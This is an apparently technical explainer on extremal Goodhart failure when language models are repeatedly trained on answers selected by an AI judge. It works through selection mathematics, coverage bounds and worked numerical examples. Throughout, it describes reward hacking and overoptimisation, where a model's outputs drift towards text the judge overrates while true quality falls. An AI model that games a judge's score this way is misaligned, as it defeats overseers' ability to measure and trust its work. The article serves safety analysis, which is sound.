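# Extremal Goodhart effects when successive model generations are selected by an AI judge

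## What an AI judge is calibrated on and what extremal Goodhart means

An AI judge is a language model or learned reward model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human. Developers of large language models use AI judges to rank finished models and to train new ones. In training, the judge scores several answers from a model, and the developer trains the next model on the highest-scoring ones. Human raters could do the same work, but more slowly and at much greater cost.

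The problem with training on a judge's scores is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training on the judge's picks changes the outputs, and after enough rounds the judge may be scoring text quite unlike the outputs it was checked on. If its scores then stop tracking quality, the failure is called extremal Goodhart.

### The training loop

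A developer gives the current model an instruction, such as to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes four answers, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 4 and 5 points. The developer keeps the answer with 5 points. This is best-of-K selection, with K equal to 4. The developer does the same for several thousand other instructions, then trains the model on the winning answers. This cycle is called a curation round. It produces a new generation of the model, which writes answers more like the winners than its predecessor did. The new generation then answers a new batch of instructions, and the cycle repeats.

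Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of this kind on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model wrote candidate answers and scored them itself. Direct preference optimisation then trained it on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse. The third generation beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0. Another AI judge scores that leaderboard, so the result does not show how much improvement a careful human would have noticed. The gains also did not extend to every subject. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics.

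A developer can also leave the judge fixed while the model improves. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the expected result as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better.

### Kinds of judge, and how developers validate them

A pointwise judge reads one answer and returns a number. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reprints a typical prompt, which tells the judge to add one point if the response is relevant, another if it addresses a substantial part of the question, a third if it answers the basic elements usefully, and so on up to five. A reward model is also pointwise, but it has no written rubric and learns to score from examples of preferred and rejected answers.

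A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a well-known prompt that tells the judge to ignore the answers' length and order, which suggests that judges don't reliably ignore them otherwise. Pointwise scores can be converted into pairwise verdicts by choosing the answer with the higher score, which is how *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, evaluates reward models.

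*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between pairwise and pointwise judging. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so pairwise judging comes to require a lot of compute. Pointwise judging requires less, but it can miss small differences, and absolute scores tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

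To validate either kind, developers collect outputs from existing models, obtain labels from a trusted standard (humans or a stronger model), and count how often the judge agrees. The judge's static accuracy is its rate of agreement on a fixed test set, before anyone trains against it. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six 2023 models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 as a pairwise judge agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

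Three public benchmarks recur in the literature on judges:

- MT-Bench, from the same work by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, and a pointwise judge grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval 2.0, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe and correct for length, has 805 instructions, and a pairwise judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.
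- Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built from 500 difficult user prompts, is also pairwise against a baseline, on a five-point scale of preference.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are checked by comparing their overall model rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Length-corrected AlpacaEval reaches a rank correlation of 0.98, and Arena-Hard reached 0.93 over 20 models. But a ranking averages over hundreds of prompts, so a judge can rank models correctly and still misjudge many of the individual answers that a curation round depends on.

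Even on individual answers, how often an AI judge agrees with humans depends on what is being compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time when the two models were close in ability, and nearly always when they were far apart. In a curation round, all the candidate answers to an instruction come from one model. Some will still be much better than others, but about 70% seems the safer guess for the judge's agreement with humans there.

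### The calibrated distribution

A judge's calibrated distribution is the range of outputs on which somebody trained it to agree with a trusted standard or measured its agreement. For the 85% figure, that range is the answers of six 2023 models to 80 questions. The figure doesn't measure how well GPT-4 judges the fifth generation of a model that has spent four rounds learning to write answers GPT-4 scores highly. Dietz makes the same point about search and question-answering systems in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, arguing that a validation study certifies a judge only for systems like those in the study and that scores outside that context are extrapolations. Her position paper cites earlier experiments, some of them her own, and reports no new ones. But the argument applies directly to a training loop, which deliberately moves models away from the validated systems.

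KL divergence measures that movement. For each output the new model produces, we divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the new model's outputs, measured in nats. If the new model drops half of what the old one used to write, by probability, and writes everything else twice as often, the ratio is 2 for every output it produces, and the divergence is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.7 nats. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples in a single step gives a divergence of about 6 nats; repeated rounds need a longer calculation.

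Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the measure has a weakness, which is that it counts movement in every direction equally. A model can change a lot in ways that affect neither its score nor its quality, while a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

Still, KL divergence makes it possible to treat movement as a budget and to ask how large a budget the calibration data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this in a simplified model where the qualities of possible responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. If the judge has learned from M comparisons and the model may move at most K nats, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

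σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a budget of roughly log(pM), then, further movement buys nothing that the data can vouch for. The logarithm makes this rather discouraging, since doubling the useful budget means squaring pM. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold-standard judge, a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality and is itself fallible. Small judges trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons followed the predicted curve closely.

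### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms that call for different responses. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes four, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. The goal here is the quality of an answer under a trusted standard, and the proxy is the judge's score.

**Regressional Goodhart** is the shortfall that occurs because selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for its noise. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably be a worse player.

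In **extremal Goodhart**, a proxy fails because selection reaches cases where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Nobody could have predicted that from data on ordinary players, even after allowing for noise.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when somebody raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them.

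**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when an agent with a different goal exploits the choice of proxy, like an aspiring professional who lies about his height.

One form of extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, occurs when the proxy relies on a simplified rule that is accurate enough over the observed range but poor beyond it. AlpacaEval's designers, for example, originally did not control for answer length because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data at hand. Length was a usable sign of quality among answers that nobody had lengthened on purpose. After the benchmark became a leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues found that merely asking one GPT-4 model for more detail raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

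The other subtype is a change in regime, where the true relation differs beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reads wind speeds above its design tolerance. Even someone who has learned exactly how its readings relate to storm damage in moderate winds can't use that relation to predict damage in a hurricane.

### Regressional and extremal failure in numbers

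Suppose the judge's score is quality plus independent Gaussian noise, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Gao and colleagues give the general formula, in which expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. That share is one half here, so outputs scoring 4 have an expected quality of 2. The score overstates their quality on average, but 2 is still far better than the average output, and outputs scoring 6 have an expected quality of 3. As long as this noise is the only source of error, selecting for higher scores raises expected quality.

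Now suppose that one output in 100,000 has some peculiarity that makes the judge give it a 7, although its true quality is −1. The figures are invented.

| Keep outputs scoring at least | Ordinary outputs kept, per 100,000 | Average quality, noise only | Average quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,865 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 234 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

At the two lower cutoffs, the flaw makes no visible difference. At the highest cutoff, flawed outputs make up nearly half of what survives, and average quality falls by almost half while the average score keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, which means training past the point where the judge's score still rises but quality under the trusted standard falls. A validation set of 1,000 ordinary outputs would have about a 1% chance of containing even one flawed case, so the judge's static accuracy would look the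 same with or without the flaw. Garrabrant notes more generally that extreme proxy values can coincide with poor results without disturbing the overall correlation, because so few ordinary cases are that extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failure often comes with little or no notice.

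The comforting half of this example holds only if the noise is Gaussian, or at least if very large errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising is useless or harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with heavy-tailed error, a model can reach arbitrarily high scores and be no better than the model it started from, even under a penalty on KL divergence. The reward models examined in that paper appeared to have light tails, which is some reassurance about those models.

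### Telling the two apart

A gap between score and quality is weak evidence of extremal Goodhart, because ordinary noise can also cause one. Regressional Goodhart can explain trusted ratings that rise more slowly than the score, but not ratings that fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues saw such a fall and concluded that either the noise broke the Gaussian assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

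A developer can run a sharper check before quality starts to fall by plotting trusted quality against judge score, once for outputs of the original model and once for a sample from the latest generation. Under the simple noise model, outputs with the same score should have about the same average quality in both plots. If the newer outputs are consistently worse at equal scores, the relation between score and quality has changed. This comparison can miss heavy-tailed noise, because the curve may then bend down at high scores without shifting between generations. The distinction hardly matters to the developer, since a line fitted at ordinary scores is misleading at high scores in both cases.

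*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* observes that the extremal category has a statistical definition, while the adversarial one refers to agents. A single output can fall under both, because where it lies is a separate question from whether someone went looking for it. Someone who wants to top a leaderboard with a null model, a program that gives the same fixed response to every instruction, has to search for text that the judge overrates. Repeated selection can arrive at similar text without anyone intending it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe almost exactly this case, in which a regulator gives an agent an incentive to pursue the regulator's metric and the agent's own selection pressure then produces an extremal failure. In a training loop, the developer is the regulator and the model is the agent.

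Adversaries also have a reason to look in extreme regions, because a few unusual cases are easier to manipulate than all the ordinary ones. A deliberate attack on a judge can therefore reveal weaknesses that matter even to a developer with no adversary, but it doesn't show how many rounds of training without an attacker it would take to find them.

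## Estimating how far repeated selection moves the outputs

The number of rounds needed to move the outputs a given distance depends mainly on how many answers the judge chooses among and how strongly it favours the highest-scoring ones. A developer can use these two quantities to estimate the movement before training. The estimate assumes idealised training, so real runs can fall well short of the estimate or overshoot it.

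### One curation round

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the loop mathematically. They had in mind people who ask an image generator for four pictures and keep one, but the mathematics is the same for an AI judge. The model produces K independent outputs, x₁ to x_K, and the curator keeps one at random, choosing x_k with probability

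exp(r(x_k)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))],

where r(x) is the curator's score for x. A one-point lead makes the curator e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to keep an output as its rival. This is soft selection, because the output with the highest score usually wins but not always.

The developer then trains the next generation on the kept outputs alone. Suppose the training is exact, meaning that the new model reproduces the distribution of kept outputs perfectly. Then the probability of an output x changes from p_t(x) to

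p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 random rivals from the current model. An output that wins more than its fair share of contests, 1/K, becomes more common, and one that wins less becomes rarer. Since nothing can win more than every contest, H(x) never exceeds K. That ceiling applies to any judge that keeps one output in K, however confident or mistaken the judge is. After T rounds of exact retraining, no output can be more than K^T times as probable as it was at the start.

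As K grows, the sampling noise averages out, and H(x) approaches exp(r(x)) divided by the average of exp(r) over the current outputs. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score), so T rounds multiply it by one proportional to exp(T · score). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. T rounds of curation with large K give the same model as one such optimisation with β = 1/T, so each extra round weakens the KL penalty in the equivalent optimisation.

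### Where the loop ends up

The main theorem says that a loop of this kind, trained only on selected outputs, converges to the top-scoring outputs of the first model. They keep their original proportions relative to each other, and the probability of everything else goes to zero. Along the way, the average of exp(score) rises each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(score)] / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest score. The loop therefore keeps moving as long as some outputs score higher than others, and stops only when they all have the same score.

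The theorem assumes that the scoring rule stays fixed, that scores have an upper limit, and that the first model already gives positive probability to outputs that reach that limit. It also assumes exact training, which requires unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution.

A language model with a maximum answer length easily satisfies the assumptions about scores, because it has finitely many possible answers and normally gives each of them some probability. The theorem's limit is then whatever text the judge scores highest out of all possible texts, which is worrying, but reaching it can take many rounds. If that text starts with a probability of exp(−500), the K^T ceiling means that best-of-4 selection would need at least 360 rounds to make it common.

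The theorem concerns the curator's score, so the phrase "optimize human preferences" in the title is accurate only if that score represents human preferences. When the curator is an AI judge, the theorem guarantees that the judge's score reaches its maximum. Quality also reaches its maximum only if the outputs the judge scores highest are in fact the best.

In one experiment from the same work, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and repeatedly selected its outputs by how confident a separate classifier was about them. This score looked reasonable, since the classifier was 92% accurate on test images and the score did not favour any class by name. But as a side effect, the ten classes became increasingly unequal as training went on, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

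### Keeping the single best answer

Best-of-K selection is hard selection, because it always picks the top-scored answer. If the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, a simple formula gives how far the outputs move.

Let F(s) be the probability that an output of the first model scores at most s. The best of K outputs scores at most s only if all K do, which has probability F(s)^K. With exact retraining, this is the score distribution of the next generation. Each further round raises it to the power K again, so after T rounds it is F(s)^(K^T), the score distribution for the best of K^T samples from the first model. Outputs with the same score keep their relative proportions throughout, so T rounds of best-of-K give the same model as a single round of best-of-N with N = K^T.

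The KL divergence follows from ranking outputs by score. Let u be an output's rank as a fraction, with 0 the worst and 1 the best. In the first model u is uniform, and after selection its density is N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under the new density. Since the average of log u is −1/N there, the result is

log N − 1 + 1/N.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression for a single best-of-N step, as an upper bound. For K = 4 the values are:

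| Rounds | Equivalent N | KL divergence from the first model, in nats | Where the median output would rank in the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | top 16% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | top 4% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | top 1% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | top 0.3% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | top 0.07% |

Five rounds of selection use only 20 samples per instruction, but they move the model as far as choosing the best of 1,024 samples from the first model. If the developer validated the judge on 1,000 of the first model's answers, about one of them would rank as high among that model's answers to the same instruction as a typical fifth-generation answer.

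An auditor who measures each generation only against the one before can easily underestimate how far selection has moved the outputs. Each round of best-of-4 selection gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the previous generation. Five rounds sum to 3.2 nats, but the outputs are then 5.93 nats from the start, because KL divergences don't add up along a path. After the first couple of rounds, each round adds nearly log 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the distance from the start.

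Selection moves the outputs less when answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound that depends on how probable the chosen output already was, which matters when a model has only a few likely answers. If the best answer already has a 10% chance, no amount of selection can push the divergence above log 10, or 2.3 nats. The same applies to a judge that gives whole points from 0 to 5 and breaks ties at random. If a fifth of the first model's answers get 5 points, the divergence levels off at log 5, or 1.6 nats, because the judge can't rank answers that all have full marks.

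### How a rare misrated output takes over

A rare flaw of the kind described earlier can also spread over several rounds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first model produces three kinds of output.

- Ordinary outputs make up 90% and have score 0 and quality 0.
- Good outputs make up 10% and have score 2 and quality 2.
- One output in a million is of a misrated kind, with score 4 and quality −2.

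With soft selection, large K and exact retraining, each round multiplies the three shares by factors in the ratio 1 : e² : e⁴, or roughly 1 : 7.4 : 54.6.

| Rounds | Misrated share | Mean score | Mean quality | KL divergence from the first model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.96 | 1.94 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 18% | 2.36 | 1.28 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 62% | 3.24 | −0.48 | 8.8 |
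| 7 | 92% | 3.85 | −1.69 | 12.7 |

For three rounds the judge looks excellent, because score and quality rise together. But the misrated kind of output grows faster than the good kind from the start, and after the sixth round it makes up most of the output. After the fourth round the mean score is 2.05, hardly more than after the third, so a developer might reasonably think that training had converged. The theorem still holds here, and the model is approaching the highest possible score, 4, at which quality is −2.

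The speed of the reversal depends on the assumption of large K. In the first round the misrated kind becomes 33 times as common, which is impossible for a judge choosing among four answers. With K = 4, the exact update gives the same reversal more slowly. Mean quality is still 1.9 after nine rounds, then falls to 0.4 after twelve and −0.9 after thirteen. With hard best-of-4 selection, mean quality is about 2 after five rounds and turns negative in the tenth.

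This suggests a rule of thumb for hard selection. A flaw the judge prefers to everything else becomes a serious problem when K^T approaches one over the flaw's initial share. With best-of-4, that takes about five rounds for a flaw that starts at one in a thousand outputs, and about ten for one that starts at one in a million. Nobody knows the initial share of a flaw they haven't found, so the rule is more useful for working out how rare a flaw would have to be at the start not to become a serious problem within a planned number of rounds.

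### What real training changes

In practice, developers work with limited samples, which lose rare outputs. Suppose the model writes four answers to each of 5,000 instructions. There is about a 2% chance that any of those 20,000 answers is of the misrated one-in-a-million kind. In the other 98% of runs, that kind contributes nothing to the first round of training, and a model that learned only from the samples would stop producing it. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues in which repeated training on a model's own outputs made the tails of the distribution disappear.

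In the unlucky 2%, the flaw spreads sooner than the exact calculation predicts. A misrated answer wins its contest and then makes up one in 5,000 training examples, 200 times its original share. Under hard selection, misrated answers would become the majority after about seven rounds instead of ten. The smooth curve in the example is therefore an average of many runs that stay clean and a few in which the flaw spreads early. One clean run is only weak evidence that the next will be clean.

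Imperfect learning can make the shift larger or smaller than the exact update predicts. A briefly trained model learns only part of the shift that selection favors. An experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of this, although it was designed for another purpose. It also used CIFAR-10, with simulated users who began with a strong preference for airplanes. If the classifier behind the scores is confident about each picture, the exact large-K update would raise airplanes from 10% of the output to about 94% in one round. In the experiment, the share rose past 95% only over the course of 20 rounds.

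The idealised formula predicted much faster change than occurred, and part of the gap may come from the selection itself. Each round kept 5,000 of 10,000 images, so if no image could win twice, the share of airplanes could at most double per round. Each round also included only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, which may have slowed the change further.

The opposite error is more worrying. A language model learns features that the winning answers share, rather than just reproducing those answers in proportion, and it may combine or exaggerate these features in answers that nobody sampled or selected. If the winners are a little more confident in tone than the losers, the next generation may write answers more confident than any of the winners. Such answers can become common, and the K^T ceiling doesn't apply to them. The ceiling also doesn't cover direct preference optimisation, which has its own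 setting for how far the model may move.

For these reasons the formula is best used as a first estimate. A developer who has kept the first model can check it by measuring the KL divergence from that model on answers sampled from the latest generation. For best-of-4 over five rounds, exact retraining predicts 5.93 nats, and no selection rule that keeps one answer in four can exceed 5 · log 4, or 6.93. A lower figure suggests incomplete learning or many ties. A clearly higher figure means the training has done something other than reproduce the selected answers, and the developer should look at what the new answers have in common.

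### Curators that change, disagree or interact

So far we have considered a single curator with fixed preferences. In Wei and colleagues' model, users gradually come to prefer whatever the model produces most, while their choices continue to shape the model. With pure curation, any possible output can then become the endpoint, instead of a single one set by the scores. At that endpoint, the model produces only that output and users have come to prefer it. Which output this is depends on where the model and the users start.

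The proof of this lock-in covers only an output that starts with more than three quarters of the probability and users who already lean towards it. The experiments start from much weaker positions. Users ended up with whichever they initially preferred, airplanes or cats. But their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so they stayed nearly fixed over the 20 rounds, and the experiments are little help in estimating what drift adds.

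A judge with frozen weights doesn't drift, so a self-rewarding model like that of Yuan and colleagues, where each generation is also a new judge, is a closer parallel. Wei's equations weren't built for that case, but they give a reason to expect that small early preferences could matter more there than under a fixed judge.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random variation to the scores to represent curators' different tastes and inconsistent ratings. The loop still converges, and for large K it favours the outputs with the highest average exp(score). Zhao et al. wrongly describe Ferbach's curator, whose choices are also probabilistic, as always picking the highest-scoring output.

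That kind of average gives a lot of weight to judges that give high scores, so a panel of AI judges may not cancel out individual errors. In the example with three kinds of output, suppose that each answer goes to one of five judges at random. One judge gives the misrated kind a 4 and the other four give it 0, while all five give good outputs a 2. The misrated kind has an average score of only 0.8, but its average of exp(score) is 11.7, against 7.4 for good outputs. It still takes over eventually, although it needs about 25 rounds to overtake the good outputs instead of 6. Averaging all five judges' scores for each answer before selecting would prevent this.

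Zhao and colleagues also prove that when some outputs score almost as high as the best, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can make pure curation end in a model that shares no outputs with the one it would otherwise have produced. For instance, if two answers score 4.00 and 3.99, adding 0.02 to the second score makes that answer survive instead of the first.

This result describes the limit of many rounds, and short runs are much less fragile. With large K, a lead of 0.01 points changes the odds between two answers by only 5% over five rounds, while a lead of 1 point changes them by a factor of about 150. A developer running five rounds should therefore worry about large errors in the judge's scores but can mostly ignore tiny ones. In both Wei's and Zhao's models, mixing enough reference data into every round removes the dependence on starting points or small score changes.

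Interaction between models is the hardest case to estimate, because a developer may not know which other judges have shaped the training data. Zhang and colleagues study two models that train partly on each other's outputs. In one experiment with image generators, one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 curated images per round to the first model's training data brought it closer to its own users' taste as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. In a setting where that share was larger, the same addition moved the model further from its users' taste.

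The paper also gives a small algebraic example in which more curation lowers a model's score even though the curated data points in the right direction. This example is less convincing than the image experiment. It compares resting points of the two-model system, but with the numbers chosen, each pass through both models can enlarge a deviation from the resting point by a factor of about 1.6, so retraining would move away from the point described. The image experiment avoids this problem because both models had settled before the comparison. A developer who trains on another model's selected outputs can't use K and T alone to estimate how far the outputs move, because part of the selection happened under a judge with different preferences.

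## Working out what the judge's measured accuracy still guarantees

A judge's static accuracy is measured on outputs from before training, but developers can still use it to calculate an upper bound on how common the judge's errors become later if they know the most that selection could have raised any output's probability. The bound is informative for a few rounds if the errors start out very rare, and otherwise for hardly any.

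### The coverage bound

Let B be the set of outputs that the judge misrates, and let e be its share of the first model's outputs. Suppose selection raises no output's probability by more than a factor C. Adding up over the outputs in B gives

p_T(B) = Σ p_T(x) ≤ Σ C · p₀(x) = C · e.

The misrated outputs therefore make up at most a fraction C × e of a later generation, whatever the type of error. Under T rounds of best-of-K selection with exact retraining, C is K^T, as the previous section showed.

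In the worst case, the judge ranks every output in B above everything else. Best-of-K then keeps a misrated output whenever at least one of the K candidates is misrated. Since T rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-K^T, the share of misrated outputs after T rounds is 1 − (1 − e)^(K^T). For e = 0.1% and K = 4:

| Rounds | C | Coverage bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
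| 2 | 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 256 | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | over 100% | 64.1% |
| 6 | 4,096 | over 100% | 98.3% |

The worst case stays close to the bound for four rounds, so no guarantee based on e and C alone can be much better. This judge rates 99.9% of outputs correctly. If a judge misrates 15% of outputs, the bound is 60% after one round, with a worst case of 48%. After two rounds the bound exceeds 100%, and the worst case is 93%.

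### Which errors a test set misses

If a certain kind of output makes up 0.1% of ordinary outputs, a test set of 1,000 ordinary outputs contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If the judge also disagrees with the trusted labels on 150 other outputs, sampling noise typically moves that count by about 11 in either direction, so one more disagreement can't be distinguished from noise.

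Ruling out such errors by random sampling requires a very large sample. To keep them below 1% of the output after five rounds, the coverage bound requires their initial share to be at most about 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the share is this low, a developer would need about 300,000 labelled outputs with no such error among them.

Errors that the judge ranks low are much less dangerous. If it ranks all of B at the bottom, best-of-4 keeps a misrated output only when all four candidates are misrated, which happens one time in a trillion for e = 0.1%. Some misrated outputs may be good answers that the developer then loses the chance to reinforce, but this doesn't fill later generations with bad answers.

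For errors in between, the effect of selection depends on their score rank. Selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by N · u^(N−1), where N = K^T and u runs from 0 to 1. With best-of-4, this factor is above 1 for the top 37% of the first model's outputs after one round, the top 6% after three, and the top 0.7% after five. Static accuracy weights all ranks equally, so by the fifth round nearly all the labels are for outputs that selection has made rarer.

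Reweighting n labels to represent a later generation reduces their effective sample size to n(2N − 1)/N², by the usual formula. A thousand labels are then equivalent to about 440 after one round (N = 4), 31 after three (N = 64) and 2 after five (N = 1,024). Scoring many outputs and labelling those near the top makes better use of the same number of labels.

### What newer theory adds on coverage

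The maximum factor C can exaggerate the danger, because selection may raise most outputs by much less. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work instead with an average. They take the factor by which selection has raised each output and average it over what the new model produces. For best-of-N with continuous scores, this comes to N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. The judge's mean absolute error on the new outputs is then at most

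√(average factor × mean squared error on the first model's outputs).

If the judge's root-mean-square error is 0.1 points on the first model's outputs, its mean error could be as large as 2.3 points after five rounds of best-of-4 selection.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can do this badly. A larger N makes a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, but the possible damage from judge error grows roughly as the square root of N. Their proof constructs cases in which a few rare answers have inflated scores, even though all scores lie within a fixed range.

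In these experiments, the damage depended heavily on the judge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 8,192 answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, by 5.6%. With the same number of candidates, a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. This is as much selection as six and a half rounds of best-of-4, so even strong selection can help if the judge is good enough on the task.

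Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure judge error in a way closer to static accuracy. They define it as how often the judge and the true ranking disagree about which of two answers from the first model is better. They prove that when the goal is to win comparisons against the first model, best-of-N is as good as any method can be, up to constants, provided the developer tunes N. If N is too large, best-of-N still selects misrated answers. This supports measuring accuracy on pairs from the model about to enter training, rather than on a public benchmark, but a good result on those pairs doesn't justify unlimited rounds.

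They also doubt that any fixed ceiling C holds for long answers from real models, because many small changes in word probabilities multiply. A weaker bound holds without such a ceiling. If a share δ of the new model's outputs have become more than M times as probable, the misrated share is at most M · e + δ, where e is the initial misrated share. For example, if 2% of the outputs have become more than 100 times as probable, an initial misrated share of 0.1% can grow to at most 12%.

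A developer who has kept the first model can estimate δ by computing each sampled answer's probability under both models. For long answers, δ may be close to 100% even at large M. The judge may still work well in that case, but its old accuracy no longer guarantees anything.

### Light and heavy tails under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning has no built-in ceiling like K^T. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations as of 2026 restrain it with the KL penalty introduced earlier, whose strength is β. Kwa and colleagues asked whether the penalty protects against judge error. They write the judge's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the judge's error.

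How much the judge's measured accuracy still guarantees depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x goes to infinity, for every t > 0.

Suppose a model raises its average score without improving its answers, by making outputs that score above s a fraction 10/s of everything it writes. This adds about 15 points if P(U > s) = s⁻³ and about 10 if P(U > s) = e⁻ˢ. The KL cost depends on how rare those outputs were to begin with:

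| Score s | Fraction needed | KL cost if P(U > s) = s⁻³ | KL cost if P(U > s) = e⁻ˢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

The KL divergence is roughly the fraction multiplied by the logarithm of how much more common the outputs have become. With the heavy tail in the third column, this logarithm grows slowly, so the divergence falls towards zero as s rises. With the exponential tail, which counts as light, the logarithm grows in proportion to s and offsets the shrinking fraction. A KL penalty therefore can't rule out enormous scores under a heavy tail. In the last row, 99.99% of the outputs are as good as before and the rest are misrated.

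Kwa and colleagues prove this without assuming that error and quality are independent. Their proof requires the score to be heavy-tailed with a finite mean. It also requires quality to be light-tailed, so that the small KL divergence keeps quality near its starting value. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that in practice KL divergence may well grow with the score.

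When the judge's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the paper reaches the opposite result: average quality grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls towards zero, provided quality itself has no upper limit. The last step of the printed proof is circular, but a shorter argument works when the tails are as light as a Gaussian's. The best model under the penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), where the judge's score U is the sum of quality V and error X. This factor equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second term favours no particular level of quality, so average quality is exactly what an error-free judge would produce with the same β.

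Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption for a real judge. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge is exact except on answers with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds Gaussian noise with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, yet at very high cutoffs nearly all the surviving answers come from the noisy range, so their average quality stops growing. They give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of that range.

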